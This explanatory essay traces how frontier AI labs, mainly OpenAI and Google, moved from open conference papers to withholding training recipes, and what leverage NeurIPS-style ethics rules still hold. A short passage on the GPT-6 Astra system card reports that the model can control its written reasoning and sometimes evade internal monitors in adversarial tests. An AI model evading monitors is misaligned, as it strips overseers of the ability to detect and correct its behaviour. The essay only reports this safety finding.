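# Frontier AI labs' retreat from open publication and what it means for the influence of machine learning conferences

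## What do machine learning conferences give researchers, and what can they demand in return?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn from data, and most of today's artificial intelligence uses it. Researchers announce their results mainly at annual conferences, of which the best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, called NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Until about 2022, the leading AI companies published their main technical advances openly, often at these conferences. Frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic whose models are among the most capable, now withhold the architecture, data and training methods of their strongest models, though they still publish a good deal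 of other work.

While the labs were becoming more secretive, the conferences were adding ethical conditions to submission. NeurIPS started doing this in 2020. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, class this as "governance from within", in which a research community sets rules for its own members without waiting for a regulator. How much such rules can influence a company depends a good deal on who values a conference acceptance and how much.

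### Why conferences and not journals

In most sciences, a researcher's standing rests on journal articles. Computer science is the only field where conference papers play the central role, according to a German Research Foundation report cited in *Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity et al., 2026). These papers are full articles, typically with nine pages of main text and an appendix of any length.

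*Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (Bouma-Sims, 2021), a history thesis that draws on interviews with eight professors, traces computer scientists' habit of publishing at conferences to the early decades of computing, when the field was small and meetings kept it connected. Researchers in industry cared less about a journal credit than about speaking at a national conference. As the field grew, journals could not keep up with the volume of papers, and conference proceedings provided the extra space. By the late 1980s proceedings had peer review and circulated about as widely as journals, so a subfield whose most prestigious outlet was a conference had little reason to switch to journals. Most of the experimental computer scientists who answered a survey for a 1994 National Research Council report preferred conferences, mainly because they were timely. In 1999 the Computing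 Research Association advised American universities not to judge candidates for tenure on journal articles alone.

In *Viewpoint* (2011), Joseph Halpern and David Parkes write that journals in other fields certify that a work has met a minimum standard, with extra prestige if the journal is a leading one, and publicize it. In computer science, conferences do both, and a journal version follows only sometimes.

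Certification is valuable because it is scarce. Tapolcai and colleagues put acceptance rates at top-tier conferences between 10% and 20%. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, about one in four, which makes it slightly less selective. Attendance gives a rough idea of the audience NeurIPS offers researchers. It had 1,354 attendees in 2010 and roughly 26,000 registrations in 2025.

Publishing at top conferences can help a researcher's career. Tapolcai and colleagues report that a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel needs a first-author paper at a top-tier conference to defend a thesis. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, counts top conferences when it assesses members and has no formal criterion for journals. Tapolcai and colleagues score a second-tier conference paper at a third of a top-tier one, and a paper at an unranked conference at a fifteenth. In their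 experience, three top-tier papers, or the equivalent, can already give a researcher a strong chance of a post abroad. They were arguing that Hungarian evaluators should give conferences more credit, and they derived the weights from an assumption about effort, so the exact ratios deserve some caution.

### From submission to acceptance

The NeurIPS main track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) describes a fairly typical procedure. Authors upload an anonymous paper by a fixed deadline. Review is double-blind, so reviewers do not know who wrote the paper and authors do not learn who reviewed it. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read. Each then rates a paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality and gives it an overall score from 1 to 6. Authors can answer the reviews but cannot revise the paper during the discussion. An area chair, who handles a batch of submissions, leads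 the discussion and proposes a decision. Senior area chairs and finally the program chairs oversee that decision.

After a paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final version, and at least one of them must register and present the work in person, or NeurIPS may revoke the acceptance. NeurIPS also publishes the reviews of accepted papers, without the reviewers' names. ICLR lets the public follow and join the discussion during review, which *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026), a study of how area chairs work, treats as rare among machine learning conferences. The study puts the whole ICLR process at three to four months, for a conference that received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025.

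A paper in this sense is one of several documents that may describe an AI system. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the archive arXiv, before or without peer review. NeurIPS allows preprints of work under submission so that authors can put a date on their results and share them quickly. By the time the conference accepts a paper, researchers may have been reading it for months. The publicity that Halpern and Parkes describe now depends little, if at all, on the conference, but the certification still does.

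A technical report is a document a company publishes about its own model, without peer review, and the company chooses what to include. A system card covers a released model's abilities, risks and safety tests, and usually includes little about how the company built it. Some companies also release open weights, which are the trained model's numerical parameters. Others can then run the model, but the release need not include the training data or code. A company can publish any of these without a conference or journal accepting it.

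Peer review does not force full disclosure either. A model's training recipe is everything someone would need to reproduce it: architecture, size, data, computing power and methods. NeurIPS (2026) accepts in its author checklist that researchers who submit a paper on a closed model may be unable to disclose its recipe. It says other researchers should have some path to reproducing or verifying the results, but limited access to the model, such as access for registered users, can be enough. A lab could therefore meet the conference's reproducibility rule and keep its recipe secret.

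### Publication as a recruiting offer

In the 2010s, companies had a practical reason to let staff publish. They wanted to hire experts in deep learning, the technique behind the current wave of AI, and many of those experts worked at universities. Albergotti (2024) writes in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that companies offered them higher pay and promised they could keep publishing their breakthroughs.

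Facebook is the best-documented case. When it asked Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer at New York University, to set up its AI laboratory in 2013, he told Mark Zuckerberg that he would not leave the university or the city. LeCun recalled in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science that the company was content for him to stay on part-time, and he kept his students and research group. He later ran the laboratory in a similar way. He told a reporter in 2016 that publishing there was "a requirement", because scientists' careers depend on their intellectual impact and a company that forbids people to discuss their work will "basically ruin their career" (Business Insider, *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*). LeCun was recruiting against Apple at the time and had good reason to stress the difference, but his own staff would have recognised the rule he described.

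The evidence for Google is more general. Albergotti names Geoffrey Hinton, another deep learning pioneer, among the academics who moved to industry while their findings continued to flow back to universities, but doesn't describe any specific promise that Google made to Hinton. Still, Google clearly did publish capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI models more able or cheaper to train. *Attention Is All You Need*, written by Google researchers, introduced the transformer, the design that OpenAI and others later used to build their language models. Publishing the paper made the design available to everyone, including Google's competitors.

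The pressure to publish worked even on Apple, which had traditionally kept its research findings in-house. In December 2016 its director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, who was also a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, announced at NeurIPS that Apple would begin to publish. SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reported that the aim was to attract and keep talent. Apple's first paper, on training with simulated images, appeared later that month (Reisinger, *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*, 2016). The paper revealed little about Apple's products, but the company had changed a long-standing policy and announced the change at an academic conference, to the people it hoped to hire.

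### The ethics rules and their penalties

In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a broader impact statement discussing the ethical aspects and future consequences of the work, good and bad (*Call For Papers*, 2020). The requirement was light. Authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the discussion did not apply, and NeurIPS (2020) assured authors that no submission would be rejected solely because of this section, though reviewers checked whether it was adequate. Separately, the call gave the conference a much stronger power to reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, for example if its primary purpose was harm or injury.

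Some researchers thought the requirement had the wrong target. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto complained that it would trivialise important issues and suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors should have to publish statements about their own impact on society. The measures NeurIPS later developed still applied to authors and their papers rather than to companies.

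The stand-alone statement lasted a year. The program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss these matters. The chairs replaced the statement with a list of questions on limitations, reproducibility, research ethics and possible harm to society. Authors in 2026 must answer each question with yes, no or not applicable, and justify the answer in a sentence or two. NeurIPS rejects papers without review (desk rejection) if the checklist is missing. Papers are generally not rejected for answering "no", and the organisers tell reviewers not to penalise authors for being honest about limitations. An author can therefore comply by admitting a problem without fixing it. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for language processing research, has based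 its checklist largely on this one.

Ethics review has run alongside these documents since 2020. Reviewers and area chairs can flag a paper for specialist comment if they see a serious concern about, for example, privacy, human subjects or security. Ethics reviewers then assess the risks and recommend changes, and the authors may reply. NeurIPS had 641 ethics reviewers in 2025, compared with 21,921 technical reviewers. Only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and adds that when papers were rejected this way in the past, their authors received guidance and an invitation to resubmit. For most flagged papers, then, the likely outcome is a revision.

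The broadest instrument is the Code of Ethics, which NeurIPS (2023) adopted that April. It covers both how researchers work and the consequences of their work. Researchers must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage and should seek consent when they build datasets about real people. NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits the circulation of work that facilitates illegal activity. Researchers who release models with a high risk of misuse should add safeguards. On surveillance, they should consult local law before they collect data in bulk, and nobody should use surveillance to predict protected characteristics or to endanger a person's well-being. The clauses on discrimination and environmental damage are softer. Researchers should "consider" whether their work could have such effects, which makes a breach hard to establish.

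The penalties in the NeurIPS code are heavier on paper than any of the others. Under the 2026 handbook, NeurIPS may investigate a paper even after publication. It may revoke the paper's published status, remove the offender from the reviewing system, pass names to sister conferences, inform the authors' home institutions and impose sanctions at future meetings. But the code covers submitted research, so a lab that trains a model and describes it only in a system card has given NeurIPS nothing to reject or revoke. And a frontier-lab author's home institution is the lab itself, which may well have approved the work.

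### Conference leverage

Conference leverage is a conference's power to change what researchers do by setting conditions for accepting their papers. It works only if researchers submit the work, the conference enforces its conditions, and the researchers would mind losing acceptance.

To enforce a rule, organisers have to detect a breach and be willing to act on it, as they sometimes are. NeurIPS (2026) reported in its June newsletter that the chairs of its track for position papers, which argue for a view, had used detection software to check compliance with a policy on AI-written text. They decided to desk-reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total. Software can screen a whole track for that kind of breach, but somebody has to judge paper by paper whether a line of research will make surveillance easier, and defend that judgement.

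Conscience aside, an author who submits to a conference has reason to comply with a rule when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that a breach leads to rejection, *v* is what the author loses if rejected, and *c* is the burden of complying. If the work is never submitted, *p* is zero and the rule has no force, however strict its wording. *v* is also smaller than the full worth of an acceptance, because a rejected author can try another venue or leave the preprint online.

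The cost *c* varies enormously. Filling in a checklist takes about an hour, dropping a dataset is harder, and abandoning a line of research may cost a company a product. A conference with enough leverage to require a checklist could have far too little to make a company give up a product. Timing raises *c* further because, as Prunkl and colleagues point out, researchers have finished the project by the time they submit it, whereas a university ethics board or a funder can step in near the start. A conference rule can change the research itself only if researchers have it in mind months before they submit. Prunkl and colleagues also hope that writing about consequences will gradually make researchers more thoughtful about what to work on next, which would not require the threat of rejection.

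The third condition can apply differently to authors and their employers. A researcher may badly want a paper accepted, for reputation or to get the next job, but the company decides what to train and whether the paper can be published at all. In the 2010s, companies also had to care about publication because the researchers they hoped to recruit wanted to publish.

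## How did OpenAI go from open papers to the GPT-4 report?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later built ChatGPT, announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges (OpenAI, 2015). It promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world. The founders hoped that a lab free of commercial pressure was "what matters most to the best in the field". Fortune (2015), covering the launch the same day, interpreted the promise as a response to laboratories that shared their papers while commercial interests guided their work.

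In its pledge, OpenAI promised only to encourage publication, whereas LeCun called publishing at Facebook a requirement. The pledge did not commit OpenAI to publishing everything or to submitting anything to peer review.

### An early plan to be less open

Three weeks later, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email thread that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The thread, which the website Internal Tech Emails has published, discussed a blog essay on whether AI should be open. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, had circulated the essay and asked for counter-arguments. Sutskever reached his conclusion after summarising the essay's worry that AI might improve very suddenly and that a safe system might be harder to build than an unsafe one. If so, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could use openly shared research to build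 the unsafe kind. Sutskever wrote that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, replied "Yup".

The exchange became public in March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) released it in response to Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI chose which emails to release and wanted to show that Musk had agreed, but Sutskever wrote his email long before the lawsuit. In the body of its post, OpenAI also ended its quotation from that email just before a parenthesis. VentureBeat printed the parenthesis, in which Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". He saw openness at least partly as a way to recruit, and he expected the need for it to pass.

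In public, OpenAI gave different reasons. In a mission statement written when it had 60 staff, OpenAI said that it published at top machine learning conferences and would "not keep information private for private benefit", though it expected to create formal processes for keeping some work private in the long term. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. Neither document mentions withholding research to stay ahead of competitors. But according to the 2024 post, OpenAI's leaders had already realised in early 2017 that their goal would cost billions of dollars a year, and late that year they and Musk decided to create a for-profit entity.

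### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI first invoked the Charter clause in February 2019, over its language model GPT-2. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and GPT-2 did this well enough to write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would not release the trained model, the dataset or the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

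For GPT-2, OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, and the code for generating text from that version. It also disclosed that the full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and had learned from 8 million web pages, which OpenAI found by following links that Reddit users had rated well. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model from these details, but it hoped to limit who did so first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

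In May 2019 OpenAI turned the experiment into a procedure it called staged release, in which it would publish increasingly large versions of GPT-2, with time in between to study how people used them. It had released the smallest version, with 117 million parameters, in February. In May it released the 345-million version and gave the two largest to partners working on AI and security, then released those two to the public in August and November. Before releasing the 345-million version, OpenAI considered, among other things, how easily people could get coherent text from it and how soon others might build their own. It judged that many groups could already train something similar.

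Language researchers were mostly unimpressed. A day after the announcement, Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) said that many academics thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking media attention. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, others objected that withholding the full model hurt academic norms of openness and made the results harder to verify. People in AI policy largely welcomed the decision as a start on norms for publishing risky research, even if they did not think GPT-2 was especially dangerous. Opinion was still divided in August, when MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers called the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

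The field's norms help explain the strong reaction. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, describes the open sharing of research artefacts as routine and expected. By that standard, a paper published without the model was incomplete.

It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which could mean that the precaution worked or that there was little to prevent. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), calls the fear about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive models so that society can adjust to each.

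The delay did little to stop copying. According to CSET, several researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would release his version in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and to other researchers. Skilled outsiders could evidently get a long way from the published description, so a lab that wanted to prevent imitation would have to withhold that too.

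### GPT-3 at NeurIPS

OpenAI described its next model in more detail than before. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. The largest, GPT-3, could attempt many new tasks when given a few examples in its input, with no further training. The paper gives the number of layers, network width, batch size and learning rate for each model. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the parameters. The paper also lists the sources of the training data and how heavily each was sampled.

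The GPT-3 paper also disclosed a mistake. OpenAI had tried to remove training text that overlapped with the benchmarks used to test the model, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining was too expensive. The researchers estimated how much the overlap had affected each result and marked the doubtful ones with an asterisk.

A section on broader impacts took up several pages. Brown and colleagues had monitored forums where participants discussed disinformation, malware and fraud to see whether people were misusing language models. They found few experiments with misuse since GPT-2 and no successful deployments. They also tested the model for bias and found, for instance, that 83% of 388 occupations were more likely to be followed by a word for a man than by a word for a woman. They estimated that generating 100 pages of text with GPT-3 used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours.

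OpenAI submitted this paper to NeurIPS in the first year of the broader impact requirement, and the reviewers took the ethical discussion seriously. One of the four reviewers whose reports NeurIPS published thought the impact section could have been a great NeurIPS paper in itself and praised the team for supplying every detail needed to reproduce the results. Another wanted more of the ethical material moved from the appendix into the main text, and answered "no" on reproducibility because only a few industry laboratories had the resources to repeat the work. The fourth and most sceptical reviewer saw little scientific insight beyond the effect of scale and thought the media had oversold the model, but still considered the paper worth accepting.

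NeurIPS then gave the GPT-3 paper one of three best paper awards. The award committee considered whether each candidate was reproducible and whether it accurately described its broader impact. It praised the GPT-3 paper's discussion as a possible example of how the community could think about the real-world effects of research. OpenAI had brought its strongest model to NeurIPS, and the conference had examined and rewarded its account of the risks. It is less certain how much the conference's broader impact requirement contributed to that account, because OpenAI had been writing about the misuse of language models since early 2019, before the requirement existed.

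Even at this high point, OpenAI's openness was limited to the paper. The company did not release GPT-3's weights, and researchers and developers used the model through a platform OpenAI controlled.

### The two documents side by side

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 and described it in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report looks much like a research paper, with an abstract, figures and references, but it includes almost none of the training recipe.

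| | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Training tokens (words or pieces of words) | 300 billion | Withheld |
| Data mix | Filtered Common Crawl 60%, WebText2 22%, Books1 8%, Books2 8%, Wikipedia 3% | Publicly available and licensed data; no named datasets or shares |
| Compute and hardware | Several thousand petaflop/s-days, on V100 chips | Withheld |
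| Architecture | Transformer with 96 layers, 12,288 units wide, with alternating dense and sparse attention | "Transformer-style"; nothing further |
| Training method | Next-token prediction, with batch sizes and learning rates | Next-token prediction, then reinforcement learning from human feedback; no settings |
| Authors | 31 people, with a list of who did what | "OpenAI (2023)" as the citation, with individual contributions at the end |
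| Peer review | Four reviews at NeurIPS | None |

The shares in the GPT-3 data mix add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a later stage of training that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer it towards answers they prefer.

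Outsiders can use numbers like those for GPT-3 to check a company's figures and plan their own models. A common approximation for the computation needed to train a transformer is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. That is roughly 3,650 petaflop/s-days, close to the figure in the paper. The GPT-4 report omits both *N* and *D*, so nobody could do the same calculation from it.

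In one sentence, OpenAI explained that the report gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", dataset construction or training method because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI had anticipated the safety reason in its Charter. The competitive reason was new, at least in this kind of document, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's old promise about private benefit.

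OpenAI also promised to give more technical detail to some third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI would therefore choose who examined the model and what they saw, whereas NeurIPS had chosen the reviewers for the GPT-3 paper.

### What the GPT-4 report disclosed

The most substantial technical result concerned prediction. Training a very large model is so expensive that a company cannot try out many versions, so OpenAI wanted to forecast GPT-4's performance from small runs. It started with the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

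*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

to their results. *C* is the training compute, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants estimated from the small runs. The first term shrinks as compute grows, while *c* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss landed very close to it.

OpenAI then tried to forecast a measure that is easier to interpret, the share of Python programming problems GPT-4 would solve in a test called HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It recorded these forecasts before GPT-4's training finished. Most were accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

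This scientific finding is useful to a competitor deciding whether to pay for a large training run, but readers have to take it largely on trust. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which outsiders do not have, and plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so the chart does not show how much compute OpenAI used.

The rest of the report was mostly about what GPT-4 could do and where it failed. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI disclosed that some exam questions had been in the training data and that it reported the lower of the scores with and without them. It dropped one benchmark after finding parts of it in the training set. OpenAI had cut back much less on safety information than on technical information, and a long system card described risks such as disinformation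 and cyberattacks, along with the company's efforts to reduce them.

### The reaction and Sutskever's reply

Critics objected less to the secrecy than to OpenAI's presentation of the report as research. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data company Nomic AI, pointed out on Twitter that the 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set. He argued that people need to know what went into a model to judge its biases and decide where not to use it. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that a company had every right to withhold such details, but that this report was masquerading as research and set a bad precedent. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Nature that closed models were a dead end for science because other scientists could not build on them.

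Sutskever answered some of this criticism in an interview with The Verge. He said OpenAI's earlier approach had been wrong, and that if AI was going to become extremely powerful, releasing it openly made no sense. He considered competition the more pressing reason for secrecy at the time, but expected safety to become equally pressing. His view had changed less than the word "wrong" suggests, since in 2016 he already thought that sharing everything was a strategy for the short or medium term. By 2023, OpenAI had ChatGPT and far less need for an open policy to attract recruits.

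### From o1 to GPT-6

In September 2024 OpenAI also began to withhold part of what its models wrote. Its new model o1 produced a long chain of reasoning before answering, but users could see only a summary of it. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of trouble. It also published charts showing that o1's accuracy rose with more computation, both in training and while answering, but left the amounts of computation off the axes.

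The gpt-oss models of August 2025 were a partial exception. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and their model card included details that OpenAI had withheld for GPT-4. The larger model had about 117 billion parameters, used about 5 billion of them per token, and took 2.1 million chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can work out its architecture, so OpenAI revealed little by describing it. The card described the training data as trillions of tokens of text with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge, but it did not list the datasets or their shares. OpenAI released neither the data nor the training code.

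OpenAI now relies on system cards for its leading models. The GPT-5 card focuses on evaluations, new safety training, and OpenAI's decision to treat the model as potentially dangerous in biology and chemistry. The training data sections in the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards both open with the stock phrase "Like OpenAI's other models". The phrase appears again in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), whose section on data and training is three short paragraphs long. The first is a single sentence on diverse datasets and the filtering of personal information, the second explains in general terms how reinforcement learning teaches models to reason, and the third is a note about comparing scores with earlier models.

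In the same card, OpenAI is frank about safety, even where the results are unwelcome. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and can sometimes evade internal monitors in adversarial tests. OpenAI also attributes part of the model's better alignment to the composition of the pretraining data, but the data section does not describe that composition.

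The EU's AI Act has led OpenAI to disclose somewhat more. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a standard form that OpenAI filled in under the Act, gives the size of the training data in broad bands. OpenAI ticked the highest band for every type of data it used: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The text alone is at least 33 times the amount used to train GPT-3. OpenAI also said it had used conversations from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, subject to users' settings, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The only public dataset it named was Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that also supplied most of GPT-3's data. The form does not give the data mix, parameter count or amount of compute.

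In June 2026 the Charter on OpenAI's website still said that OpenAI published most of its AI research "today". Altman's *Our principles*, from April of that year, contains no commitment to publish research. The Charter's other prediction, that sharing safety work would become more important, has held up better, but much of this sharing happens outside conferences. OpenAI's alignment researchers now have a blog, which *Hello World* introduces as a kind of lab notebook for early or narrow work that would otherwise have gone unpublished.

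## What did Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese labs do?

In the twelve months before OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training recipe in March 2023, Google published two detailed recipes, one from DeepMind, which it had owned since 2014, and one from Google Research. Google stopped publishing such recipes within two months of the GPT-4 report. Anthropic had never regularly published them, Meta continued to do so into 2024, and several Chinese companies still publish much of a recipe along with a model's weights.

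### Google's recipes of 2022

DeepMind's recipe appeared in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which researchers usually call the Chinchilla paper after the model in it. A company with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text, and DeepMind wanted to know which split works best. Its researchers trained models of many sizes and fitted the formula

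*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

to their final losses. *N* is again the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E*, like the constant *c* in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, is the loss that would always remain. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Since training takes about 6*ND* operations, a fixed budget forces a trade-off between the two.

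The researchers also looked for the best trade-off more directly, by picking nine compute budgets, varying the model's size within each, and finding the size with the lowest loss. In another method, they followed the training curves of models of fixed size and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. All three methods implied that size and data should grow at about the same rate, whereas earlier research at OpenAI had favoured increasing size faster than data. Given ten times as much compute, a company that followed the older estimate would build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Under DeepMind's result, it would multiply both by roughly 3.2.

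DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute it had used for an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. The paper gives the number of layers, the network's width, the learning rate, the batch size and the share of each source in the training data.

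DeepMind estimated that the large models of the day were much too big for the compute used to train them, and that a model of GPT-3's size needed over 4.2 trillion tokens, fourteen times what GPT-3 had received. Competitors could apply this finding immediately. A version of DeepMind's paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

Google Research was similarly open about PaLM. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) wrote in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that the model had 540 billion parameters and that Google had trained it on 6,144 of its own AI chips, called TPUs. They reported that training used 57.8% of the chips' theoretical capacity, the highest yet for a language model of that scale, partly because a change to the transformer let two of its steps run in parallel. Code made up 5% of the training data, and 22% was in languages other than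 English. The full paper included a datasheet on the training data and an analysis of bias in the model's output.

### PaLM 2 and Gemini

When Google announced PaLM 2 in May 2023, it described the model as smaller and more efficient than PaLM but would not reveal its size or how much text it was trained on. CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) reported both figures from internal documents, giving 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. By the 6*ND* approximation, training PaLM 2 took about 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times as many as PaLM, despite its smaller size. Nobody could have worked this out from Google's announcement. According to CNBC, Google cited competition as its reason for withholding such details, as OpenAI had.

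Google introduced its next family of models in *Gemini* (2023), a technical report covering three sizes called Ultra, Pro and Nano. The report gave parameter counts only for the two versions of Nano, which were small enough to run on a phone. For the largest models, Google wrote that it chose the number of training tokens using the method in the Chinchilla paper. That method recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, so training a model with *N* parameters takes roughly 6*N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² operations. Readers could have used the total compute to estimate Ultra's size and the amount of training data, but Google withheld that figure too. It described the hardware only as a large fleet of TPUs in several data centres.

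Google disclosed much more about how it kept that fleet running. At this scale chips fail constantly, and saving the whole model to storage at regular intervals wastes time. Google kept spare copies of the model in memory and recovered from those, which raised the share of time spent on useful training from 85% to 97%. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) follows the same pattern. It describes the models as sparse mixtures of experts, a design that passes each token through only part of the network. It also explains how Google found faulty chips by repeating suspicious training steps. Google repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats involved real hardware errors. But the paper does not give the number of parameters, the number of tokens or the total compute. The engineering lessons are most useful to a company that trains on Google's chips.

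| | Chinchilla (2022) | PaLM (2022) | PaLM 2 (2023) | Gemini 1.0 (2023) | Gemini 2.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 540 billion | Withheld (leaked: 340 billion) | Nano only: 1.8 and 3.25 billion | Withheld |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 780 billion | Withheld (leaked: 3.6 trillion) | Withheld | Withheld |
| Layers and width | Published | Published | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
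| Training data | Shares of each source | Shares of each source | General types | General types | General types |

For newer models, Google relies on model cards, short documents much like OpenAI's system cards. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it was including more essential information than before. For architecture and training data, the later *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. Google is more open with its smaller Gemma models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page offers the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and links to a technical report.

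### Google's rules for its own researchers

In February 2023, before PaLM 2 came out, Google's longtime head of AI, Jeff Dean, told the research division at a quarterly meeting that Google would share papers only after it had turned the work into products. The Washington Post reported this in May in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023), citing two people who knew about the meeting. Dean had run his department like a university, and its researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. He told staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading those papers.

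Employees watching the meeting online responded with upbeat emoji, hoping that Google would regain its lead. The rules had already tightened for language model researchers in December 2022, after executives declared a "Code Red" over ChatGPT. One former researcher told the Washington Post that a paper could need repeated, intense reviews with senior staff. Researchers worried that a competitor would publish the same result while they waited. Some also suspected that Google could use the approval process, set up to protect trade secrets, to bury controversial work or criticism of its products, such as a 2020 study of the harms of large language models that Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its Ethical AI team, had co-written.

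Google DeepMind, formed in April 2023 when Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind, had more formal publication rules by 2025. That year, the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former research scientists and reported that the laboratory had made it harder to publish, in an article partly reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made Gemini look worse than other models. A current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

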